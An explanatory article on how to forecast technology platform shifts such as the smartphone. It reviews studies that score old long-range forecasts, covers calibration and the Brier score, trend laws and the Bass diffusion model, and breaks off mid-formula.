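# Forecasting the long-run effects of new technology platforms: why the impact of the smartphone was missed, and what that means for predicting markets such as digital advertising

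## What does a forecast of a platform shift have to predict?

A platform shift is a change in the basic technology that many other products and businesses depend on. The best-known recent example is the move from personal computers to smartphones. Firms that had reached people online through websites built for desktop screens now needed an app or a mobile page, and they could often tell where their customers were. Banks, taxi companies, newspapers and advertisers all rebuilt part of their business around the smartphone.

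An ordinary product improvement has little effect on surrounding businesses. When phone makers went from monochrome to colour screens, buyers got a nicer phone and other industries carried on much as before. The distinction between an improvement and a platform shift is blurry, and easier to make afterwards. A phone camera was one more feature in 2001, but photo-sharing companies later depended on it. A rough test for a platform shift is whether firms outside the industry have to redesign what they sell. Economists call a product or service that makes another more valuable a complement, as apps are to phones. A platform shift replaces one set of complements with another.

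### Where the idea comes from

People in business often call such a change a "paradigm shift", a phrase that comes from the philosophy of science. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared assumptions and model solutions within which the scientists of a period work, and described revolutions in which one paradigm replaces another. The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the term to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). A technological paradigm is a settled way of solving a class of problems, and a trajectory is the series of improvements that engineers make within it. Dosi argued that technical progress comes from the interaction between technical and economic factors. He disputed both the demand-pull account, in which the market picks among existing technical options, and the technology-push account, in which new technology arrives largely independently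 of economic activity.

The distinction matters to a forecaster because past measurements are a fair guide within a trajectory but a poor one when the paradigm changes. A trend may continue but no longer matter. For example, makers of early mobile phones competed on battery life, but smartphone buyers then accepted a device they had to charge every night.

Economists also use the term "general purpose technology", which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg applied to the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995). They identified three characteristics of such technologies: many other sectors use them as an input, they have a lot of room to improve, and they have "innovational complementarities". This last term means that research in the sectors that use the technology becomes more productive as the technology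 improves. A faster phone chip, for instance, gives a mapping company a reason to develop live navigation, which in turn gives the phone maker a reason to fit a faster chip. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also noted that each side has trouble forecasting what the other will do, which can slow both down. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) adds a fourth characteristic, network effects, where each additional user makes the technology more valuable to the others.

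A platform shift is usually a smaller event than the arrival of a general purpose technology. Smartphones run on semiconductors, and the argument below doesn't depend on whether smartphones count as a general purpose technology themselves. But they share a feature that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described in such technologies: what the technology ends up doing depends on inventions that people in other industries have yet to make.

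### Five ways to be right or wrong

Someone who predicted in 2000 that people would soon carry the internet in their pockets was right, but the prediction gave an investor almost nothing to act on. A forecaster can be right or wrong about five separate things: whether the technology will exist, when it will arrive, how many people will use it, which firms will profit, and how life and markets will change. The car can illustrate these, since DeSantis (2024) lists it, along with the steam engine and electrification, as a common example of a general purpose technology.

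The least demanding forecast is that a technology will exist. Anyone who predicted in 1880 that a petrol-driven carriage would one day run on ordinary roads was right by 1886, when Karl Benz patented one. But nothing can refute a prediction like this if it has no date.

A forecast of a platform shift has to include a date. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it is about, and a long-range forecast has a horizon of ten years or more. Forecasters can predict at least two dates, the date of the first sale and the date when the technology comes into common use, and these can be far apart. Ford's Model T, which began to make driving affordable for ordinary American households, came out in 1908, twenty-two years after Benz's patent.

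A forecast also has to predict how widely a technology will spread. The United States had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900 and about 23 million in 1930. New products tend to spread along an S-shaped diffusion curve, and the early part of the curve looks much the same whether adoption levels off at one household in twenty or at nearly all of them.

Forecasting the winners means forecasting market structure, meaning how many firms sell in a market, how they divide the revenue, and what keeps rivals out. Hundreds of American firms tried to make cars in the early years, but by the late 1930s General Motors, Ford and Chrysler sold roughly nine in ten. The winner may be an incumbent, a firm that already leads a market when the new technology arrives, or a company that nobody yet counts as part of the industry.

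Effects are the widest and vaguest category. The car made the commuter suburb and the out-of-town shopping centre possible, but neither follows obviously from an engine.

A forecast can get some of these five right and others wrong. Benedict Evans, who covered European mobile operators for investors in 2001, later described in *Mobile, smartphones and hindsight* what a wholly correct forecast from that year would have contained. The devices would need a decade to become mass-market, and billions of people would then use them for everything in the futuristic concept videos. Hardware makers would earn little from this, apart from Samsung, then second-tier, and Apple, a faded computer company with no mobile experience that had just launched an expensive music player. The phones would be real computers on the open internet. The mobile operators, who had paid for the networks, would get none of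 the new business.

Whether the platform would exist hardly features in that list, because the industry already assumed it would. European operators had spent €110 billion on radio spectrum for 3G, the third generation of mobile networks, over a few months in 2000, in large part because of the promise of data services. Evans wrote the list in hindsight, so it isn't evidence that anyone could have produced it at the time. It is better read as a specification of what a forecast would have had to predict. Evans concludes from it that "the big picture 20 years out is actually the easy part", a claim that scored forecasts can test.

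Suppose a forecaster has a 70% chance of being right about whether the platform will exist, and a 70% chance at each further step, given success at the earlier ones. The chance of getting all five right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so even a forecaster who is good at every step will usually get at least one wrong. How much that matters depends on what the forecast is for. An engineer planning network capacity needs the number of users but not the name of the winning phone maker, while a Nokia shareholder needed to know the winner and could do without the number of users.

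### Scoring an old forecast

To score a forecast, a researcher needs a clear claim, a date, a tolerance window (how far off the date may be and still count as right) and an outturn (what actually happened). The researcher has to make choices about each of these, and those choices can determine whether the forecast is scored as right or wrong.

If someone had predicted in 2005 that half of the world's people would go online with a phone of their own by 2020, the forecast would have been right to the year. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), a report from GSMA, the trade body of the world's mobile operators, puts the share at 49% for 2019 and 51% for 2020.

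If "phone" is changed to "smartphone", the forecast seems to have come true about three years late, with the world crossing the halfway mark in about 2023. GSMA (2023) reported in October of that year that 49% of humanity was using the internet on a smartphone, and by the end of 2024 the share who did so on a smartphone of their own was 54%. The forecast fails if the scorer allows one year either side, but passes if the window is 30% of the horizon, here four and a half years. A proportional window is reasonable, since nobody expects the same precision at fifteen years as at two, but it is generous to long-range forecasters, and readers should know when a scorer has used one.

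The older a forecast is, the harder its wording is to interpret. Evans recalls that in the early 2000s the division between a smartphone and a "feature phone", an ordinary handset with a few extras, was much less clear than it later became, and that a large European operator did not separate the two in its sales categories. A forecaster in 2001 may have had the right device in mind but not the right word for it. Whoever scores the forecast should decide whether that counts before looking at the result.

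Even the recorded result against which a forecast is judged can change. In 2023, GSMA estimated that 4.6 billion people were using mobile internet at the end of 2022. The 2025 edition puts the figure for the same year at 4.38 billion, because GSMA revises its estimates as new data come in. A difference of about 220 million could change whether a close forecast counts as correct.

It is fairer to judge forecasts of quantities by the ratio between forecast and outcome than by percentage error, which makes overestimates look far worse than equivalent underestimates. If a forecaster expects 100 million users and the platform gets 400 million, the forecast is 75% too low. If those numbers are swapped, the forecast is 300% too high, even though it is wrong by a factor of four in both cases.

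Forecasts of effects are the hardest to score. "Phones will change how people make friends" has no threshold or date, so most scorers would have to throw it out. A scored record is therefore likely to include more forecasts of existence and timing than of effects, which many readers most want to know about. The record will also mislead if it includes only famous blunders, because a collection of failures can't show how often forecasters fail.

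### Probabilities and calibration

Some forecasters give a probability instead of a yes or no. A single forecast of this kind is nearly impossible to judge. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been sound, because it implied that the event would fail to happen three times in ten. We can instead collect many forecasts and check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Here is an example with forty forecasts from an invented forecaster.

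| Probability stated | Number of forecasts | Number that came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% |

This person is well calibrated at 20% and 60% and looks overconfident at 90%, but ten forecasts are too few to be sure. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer out of ten right at the 90% level about 7% of the time by chance.

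Good calibration is also not enough. Twenty-one of the forty events happened, so somebody who answered 52.5% to every question would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both abilities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so zero is perfect and lower is better. The forecaster in the table scores 0.223, compared with 0.249 for always answering 52.5%, so the forecaster did know something, though not much.

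This method works poorly for platform shifts, because there have been few of them and they take decades to play out. Ten forecasts about smartphones are also not ten independent trials, since most of them would have failed together if the device had flopped. Many old technology forecasts give no probabilities, so a scorer can only count hits and misses and measure the size of the error.

### The smartphone, 1999 to 2026

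| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | The Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo launches i-mode, an internet service for mobile phones. The Canadian firm Research In Motion sells its first BlackBerry, a pocket email device. |
| 2000–2002 | The first phones with Symbian, an operating system that Nokia shared with other makers, go on sale. BlackBerry adds voice calls. |
| 2007 | Apple announces the iPhone in January and starts selling it in June. |
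| 2008 | Apple opens its App Store in July. The first phone with Google's Android system goes on sale in October. |
| 2020 | Half of the world's population uses the internet on a mobile device of their own. |
| 2023 | GSMA reports that 54% of the world's population owns a smartphone. |

Nobody living through these developments could see them as steady progress towards one destination, though the dates look that way when listed. By 2001 Japanese phones had colour screens and, between them, offered a camera and downloadable apps with built-in payment. Evans still regards them as a "bridge", a solution that worked for a time but led nowhere, because the operators specified the phones and controlled what ran on them. The pocket organisers of the same years were another bridge. In Europe, sales of the older smartphones, BlackBerrys and Nokia's main Symbian line, grew strongly for more than two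 years after Apple's announcement, then collapsed within a quarter of each other.

How many people use the technology now also depends on the definition. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over own any kind of mobile phone. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026) reports 5.8 billion individual mobile subscribers, around 70% of the world's population. According to GSMA, about 4.8 billion people, or 59%, used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2025. By the narrowest definition, people who go online with their own smartphone, there were 4.4 billion users at the end of 2024.

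Growth in mobile internet use has slowed. About 160 million people began using it in 2025, down from 190 million the year before, and another 3.1 billion live within range of a mobile broadband network but do not use it (GSMA, 2026). The price of a handset is the largest obstacle in the poorer countries GSMA surveyed, and it is rising. Memory chips cost more than twice as much in early 2026 as they did the previous summer because AI data centres bought up supply, and forecasters now expect the largest annual fall in smartphone shipments on record.

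## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Published accuracy scores for old long-range forecasts range from under 10% to over 90%. Forecasters differ in skill, but a good part of that spread comes from what the scorers chose to count. The largest study applied a single written rule to many forecasters, so its figures are the easiest to interpret.

### About one forecast in three

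*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 long-range forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The documents included two NASA surveys of space technology, several United Nations projections and *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about population and resources. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, commissioned the study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts when choosing causes to fund. Mullins's team excluded eight forecasts it could not assess and established what had happened for 435 of the other 761.

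A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, or within the forecaster's range of years if they gave one. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (about 35%) succeeded.

Technology forecasts were about as accurate as the rest, at 37%, compared with 41% for demographics and 40% for natural resources. Economic forecasts came last at 18%, a gap too large to put down to chance. Mullins notes that over half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which have a below-average record, so the method may partly explain the gap. Economic forecasts also tend to give a number, which probably makes them harder to get right. One forecast was that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year through the 1990s. There are many ways to miss a figure like that, whereas a forecast that some device will exist can only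 be right or wrong. A forecast of an industry's revenue is an economic forecast, even if the industry is a technical one.

The success rate hardly varied with the horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 36% beyond twenty. But the allowed error also grew with the horizon, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine years for a thirty-year forecast. Mullins modelled random guessing under the same rule and found that a guess would have about a 12% chance of success at ten years and a 32% chance at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did much better than guessing, while the longest ones may have done little better.

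Averaged over all horizons, the random guess succeeds 21% of the time. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, wrote later that he did not find this baseline convincing (Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). One weakness is that the model takes it for granted that the event happens at some point within 59 years, and many of the forecast events have never happened at all. After removing twelve extreme misses, Mullins had 423 forecasts to analyse, and a date of occurrence for only 236 of them. Nearly two thirds of those 236 fell inside the window. When a forecast failed, the usual reason was that the event had not happened, and bad timing was less common. (Some of the undated forecasts said that a situation would stay as it was, and for these the team did not look for another date.)

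The same gap affects another of Mullins's findings, that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. That comparison includes only events that have occurred. If somebody predicted an event for 1990 and it still hasn't happened, the forecast was too early, but the comparison leaves it out.

### Computing and communications do better

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and academia to grade each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that came true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts received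 an average grade of "Okay" or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. When Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields, those in computers and communication were about 80% correct, while every other field was below about 50%. The best-rated forecasts included cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers. Among the worst were human hibernation, which Kahn and Wiener listed twice (once for hours or days, once for months or years), and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 forecasters could see that computing and communications equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper for some time, whereas there was no comparable trend for hibernation.

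Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, compared the 45% success rate with how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it a "great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive by then. Their next list supports this reading, since it contained 25 "less likely" innovations that they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each of the main hundred should have had a probability above 83%. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. Their wording also allows a milder interpretation, and they wrote that the book was not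 an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks they were overconfident even on the milder reading.

Military forecasts from the 1990s show a similar difference between fields. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about ground warfare technology in 2020. The statements came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, an Army planning project and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded them on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four grading each statement. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally used the prevailing grade, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

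The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about collecting, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 4% of the time, whether or not half-right forecasts count as successes. A perfect score was impossible because some forecasts contradicted each other. One source predicted that a gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun by 2020, and another predicted that no such gun would be available on land or in the air.

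Kott and Perconti's average of 0.76 is much higher than Mullins's 37% for technology, but their test was easier. They counted a technology as having arrived if anyone in any technologically developed country had tested a complete prototype, offered it for sale, or used it even experimentally. They chose this standard because, in their view, scoring by impact or adoption confuses a technology's maturity with market and competitive conditions. That makes sense for an army, which may need a weapon only if a war breaks out, but someone forecasting a platform shift mostly wants to know about those market and competitive conditions.

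These results partly support Evans's claim that the big picture twenty years out is the easy part. It does seem to have been easier in computing and communications, which include the smartphone. But the 80% score is for predicting what kind of thing would exist by a distant date. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers", for example, includes no number of users and no company names.

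### One forecaster, scores from 7% to 94%

The lowest scores for individual forecasters come from Dan Luu, a software engineer who took a list of well-known futurists from Wikipedia and graded those whose predictions were old enough to assess. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, scored 10%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu could not give the others a meaningful percentage because they had made too few checkable predictions, or their predictions were too vague or too far ahead. Dixon's errors show how a real trend can mislead a forecaster. In 1998 he saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and wrongly predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005.

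Luu graded strictly on whether a prediction came true but leniently on the reasoning behind it. Dixon got credit for predicting that careful people would back up their data online, although his reason was that a full backup would take thousands of floppy disks. Kaku's 3% covers only the first part of one book, because Luu stopped reading somewhere in the middle.

Ray Kurzweil rates 86% of his predictions for 2009 as entirely or essentially correct. In Kurzweil (2010), *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if what it described was only a few years away, which he thought fair because the book made its predictions by decade. An earlier tally, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's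 Slippery Futurism*, divided the book into 108 predictions and counted 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94% altogether. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil repeated the 86% figure, added that 78% had been right "exactly to the year", and named self-driving cars as a miss. The 78% claim is stronger than anything in his review, where he wrote that the book did not specify years.

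For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 statements and asked nine outside volunteers to grade them, giving each the whole list in a different random order. Across all their grades, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%.

| Grader | Predictions graded | Share judged right |
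|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | The same book, split into 172 statements | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same book | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions | 7% |

Some of the disagreement is about what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 "most portable computers will not have keyboards". A critic marked this false, presumably thinking of laptops, nearly all of which had one. Kurzweil answered that music players, cameras, phones, tablets and game players are portable computers too, and that most of them had no keyboard. He has a point, because his original sentence described devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, which fairly describes a smartphone. But many phones sold in 2009 had keypads for typing messages, and a grader who counts a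 keypad as a keyboard could still mark the prediction wrong.

His defence of another prediction is weaker. He had written that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted phones and music players that people carried in shirt pockets or hung from belt loops, even though these were not embedded in the clothing.

A forecast's accuracy score also depends on how the grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list splits this into two statements. One volunteer later reported marking the intelligent roads false and the conventional local roads true, which gave Kurzweil one out of two even though the only interesting part of his forecast was wrong.

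Armstrong's figures deserve the most weight of the four because several people other than Kurzweil graded the predictions independently. The figures are still quite uncertain. The volunteers came from two online forums and may have missed obscure technologies that existed, and more than a tenth of the grades were "cannot decide". A range of 30–42% would put Kurzweil near the average for technology forecasts in Mullins's study, although he rates his own record very highly.

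### Why the scores range so widely

Muehlhauser lists a 1972 forecast among the well-specified ones in Mullins's data. It was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000. The concentration was about 327 ppm when the forecast came out and about 370 ppm in 2000, and it reached 380 ppm around 2005.

| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Did it reach 380 ppm by 2000? | Fails, at about 370 ppm |
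| Window of 30% of the horizon | Did it reach 380 ppm within 8.4 years of 2000? | Passes, about five years late |
| Window of 15% of the horizon | Did it reach 380 ppm within 4.2 years of 2000? | Fails |
| Partial credit | How much of the forecast rise of 53 ppm had happened by 2000? | About 80%, or "mostly true" |
| Direction | Did the concentration rise substantially? | Passes |

Which of these rules is suitable depends on how the forecast will be used. An engineer with a deadline needs the first, while someone choosing a research field for the next thirty years might be content with the last. The choice of rule also changes the score for a whole collection. Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts score 0.76 as an average of the grades, 0.81 as the share that were at least half right, and 0.89 as the share that pointed to a promising direction of research. The last measure counts forecasts of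 systems that engineers were still trying to build.

The grading method made an even bigger difference for nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Luu scored them 4.5 out of 9 as written, but between 7 and 8 when grading on whether they were roughly right about the direction of events.

Most old forecasts are less precise than the one about carbon dioxide. One from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that when this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

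Even forecasts that look precise can be ambiguous. Muehlhauser's examples of clear statements include a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. New cars sold that year averaged about 28.5, within that range. The cars actually on the road averaged about 22, because many of them were old and official tests overstate mileage. Someone who used the forecast to plan petrol supplies would have bought far too little.

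Scorers also disagree about what to do with hedged predictions. Mullins excluded statements that something "may" or "could" happen, and treated "probably" and "likely" as "will". Luu also left Kaku's "may" statements unscored, since no outcome could refute them. But when a source said that a technology might become available by 2020 given enough progress in another field, Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a plain statement that the technology would be available. Cautious forecasters could therefore gain or lose credit for a stronger claim than they had made.

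Mullins could not verify 326 of the 761 assessable forecasts, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of good sources. The overall success rate would be 20% if all of those had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is plausible, but the published 35% is accurate for the whole set only if the unverified forecasts resemble the others. They may well not, because records are easier to find for things that happened and became important than for things that never caught on, and official statistics cover population much better than they cover the adoption of forgotten machines.

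The choice of documents may matter as much as any rule. In Mullins's study, all seven verified forecasts in a 1983 report on farming were right, while the only one in a 2000 report from the US National Intelligence Council was wrong. Among documents with at least twenty verified forecasts, the success rate ranged from about two in three for one of the NASA surveys to about one in six for a 1964 study by RAND, an American research institute. An earlier study from Mullins's firm, with the same 30% window, found that only 14% of technology forecasts beyond ten years succeeded, according to Kott and Perconti. Mullins's 37% comes from a different set of documents, which Open Philanthropy had picked partly for their analytical rigour. Kott and Perconti kept only works with specific technical claims about 2020. They describe the accuracy of some of the thriller's technologies as "uncanny", but most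 thrillers from 1991 are not in any of these datasets.

Selection can also happen earlier, when forecasters decide what to predict. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu looked at them, mainly by taking the safe side against people with extreme opinions. This is a real skill, but a forecaster who works this way will never predict a big change until it is nearly certain. To separate skill from easy questions, a scorer would need to compare each forecast with what an informed person would have predicted at the time, or with a simple trend line. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons are rarely available for old long-range forecasts.

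### Developments that nobody listed

All of these studies grade only the forecasts that people wrote down, so they don't count the technologies that forecasters missed. A forecaster who lists ten technologies and sees eight arrive scores 80%, even if the list left out the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti say this is perhaps a far more profound limitation of their work than any problem with the grading, and that other studies of technology forecasts share it. They argue that for an army, failing to foresee a technology is as serious as predicting one that never arrives, because an adversary may have it.

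In statistics, precision is the share of listed predictions that came true, and recall is the share of important developments that were on the list. If a forecaster made ten predictions and eight came true, precision is 80%. If twenty important technologies arrived during the same period and only five of them were among those eight successes, recall is 25%. The studies above measure something like precision, but none of them measures recall.

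Recall is hard to measure because somebody has to decide which developments were important. A fair test would need a list of what mattered in 2000, written by people who had not seen the forecasts, and a search through the forecasts for each item. The result would depend on how specific the items were. Many forecasters of the 1960s might get credit for "the internet" as a single item, but most of them would get much less if the list had separate items for web search, online shopping and social networks.

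The scores also give every prediction the same weight. In Albright's count, hibernation for a few hours and the pervasive use of computers in business each count as one forecast. An investor who had put equal money into each of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations might have done very well with 45% of them right if the successes included the computer industry, and badly with 90% right if they did not.

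Forecasters are more likely to omit a technology's effects than the device itself, and they predict effects less accurately when they do include them. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made over those fifty years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Any of these scorers would have marked a 1995 prediction that people would carry phones with built-in cameras by 2010 as fully correct, even if it left out photo-sharing companies, app stores and the collapse of the market for cheap cameras.

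## Which forecasting methods work better, and how far ahead?

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by scientific advisers to the American government, sorts technology forecasting methods into four kinds. Forecasters can ask specialists for their judgment (expert elicitation), extend a measured trend (trend extrapolation), build a mathematical model, or write scenarios, which are accounts of how the future might go. Trend extrapolation has the best record, but it needs years of measurements, and a new platform has no sales history.

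### Success rates by method

Mullins sorted the verified forecasts by the method behind them. The table leaves out two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each.

| Method | Verified forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis (direction of change, without fitted numbers) | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
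| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Expert elicitation | 61 | 10 | 16% |

If quantitative trends and expert elicitation were equally good, a gap this large would come up by chance about once in 10,000 tries. But that calculation treats the 61 expert forecasts as independent, and 60 of them came from the 1964 RAND study (the other came from the National Intelligence Council's 2000 report). We therefore can't tell from the data whether the 16% applies to expert elicitation in general or mainly to one panel and the questions it answered.

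The RAND study used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop a forceful member from swaying the rest. According to the National Research Council, this panel had to list breakthroughs it considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. That question encourages wishful answers, so a different panel might not have done better. Some of the trend analysts had an easier task, such as projecting city growth from decades of population figures.

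Success rates also vary widely among documents that share a method. The three that used quantitative trends ranged from 20% to 68%, a wider gap than that between the best and worst methods in the table.

Mullins concludes that every method beats random guessing, but the results for experts don't support this. With outliers removed, their success rate was 17%, below the 21% that Mullins's model predicts for guessing. The test checked only whether a method did significantly worse than guessing, so the finding that experts did not is no evidence that they did better.

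Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that quantitative methods were the most accurate, but their results were more favorable to experts. Expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that had happened at some point, even if earlier or later than predicted. Fye et al. conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

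Mullins's data support the second half of that conclusion. Expert forecasts that came true missed the date by ten years on average, compared with about five and a half years for quantitative trends. The data don't support the first half, because Mullins could find a date of occurrence for only 19 of 58 expert forecasts, against 52 of 78 for quantitative trends. The same firm produced both studies, so different scoring habits are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The choice of documents is a more likely explanation, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

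The evidence on how to use experts is better than the evidence on whether to use them. Mullins cites older research in which averages of separate judgments were markedly more accurate than forecasts a group worked out together, and in which statistical forecasts became less accurate after experts adjusted them.

### Extending a trend

Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled roughly every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

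cost after *t* years = cost today × e^(μ*t*)

Here μ is the yearly rate of change of cost, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated μ at −0.50 for transistors, so their cost fell by about 39% a year. They estimated it at −0.10 for solar panels and −0.02 for American milk.

Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, relates a product's unit cost to the total number made so far instead of to time. Each time this cumulative output doubles, the unit cost falls by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20% and a gadget costs $100 when its makers have produced a million, it will cost $80 at two million and $64 at four million, however long that takes.

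The two laws give the same forecast whenever cumulative output grows at a steady rate. If it grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years, so a 20% cost reduction per doubling means costs fall by about 7% a year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both laws on 51 products and found that they forecast about equally well, because output mostly grew at a steady rate.

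That test gave Wright's law some advantage, because Lafond and colleagues used the actual figures for later production. A forecaster in 2000 predicting the price of a handset in 2010 would first have needed to know how many handsets people would buy, which depends partly on the price. Wright's law is more useful for "what if" questions, such as how much cheaper solar panels would become if governments ordered twice as many. Even then, it works only if higher production causes the cost to fall.

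Farmer and Lafond measured how quickly trend forecasts become less accurate further into the future. They used cost data for 53 technologies, from memory chips to Japanese beer. For each possible starting date in the past, they fitted a trend to the previous six years of costs and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by the average trend plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. A fall that stalls for two years therefore doesn't catch up later, except by luck. In its simplest form the model implies that the average squared error grows in proportion to

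τ + τ²/*m*

where τ is the horizon in years and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to fit the trend. The first term comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The second comes from getting the slope slightly wrong at the start, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation. The next table takes the square root, to show the typical error as a multiple of one year's typical shock.

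| Years ahead | Trend fitted to 5 yearly changes | Trend fitted to 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger at every horizon because good and bad years tended to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond added this pattern to the model, the predicted squared error roughly doubled and matched the data.

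In these results, trend forecasts lose accuracy gradually, so how far ahead they are useful depends on how much error the user can tolerate. In 2013 a solar panel cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond's fitted values give a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with roughly a two-thirds chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents and a 5% chance that it would be no lower than in 2013. That range is wide, but it could still be quite useful to an energy planner.

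The test was easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their full price histories showed no clear improvement, which nobody could have known at the start. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. For several decades, experts also underestimated American nuclear costs by about a factor of three. Beyond eleven years, progress also seemed slightly slower than the trend implied.

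Shocks can be large even in the industries that look steadiest. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of memory chips fell by about 36% in a typical year. Memory prices doubled between the summer of 2025 and early 2026, a shock of about three standard deviations relative to that record.

### Predicting how many people will buy

A falling cost doesn't reveal how many people will want the product. For that, forecasters often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It divides the reasons for buying into two. Some people buy on their own initiative or because of advertising, and others buy because people around them already have the product. In any year,

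new buyers = (*p* + *q* × share of the market that has already bought) × people in the market who have not yet bought

The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the chance that someone who hasn't bought yet will do so this year without being influenced by existing owners. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly existing owners influence the rest. The market ceiling is the total number of people who will ever buy. Together, these produce an S-shaped diffusion curve. Sales grow slowly while there are few owners to imitate, then quickly, then shrink as fewer potential buyers remain.

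Take a product with a ceiling of 100 million people, *p* of 0.003 and *q* of 0.4. Yearly sales peak at the time

ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

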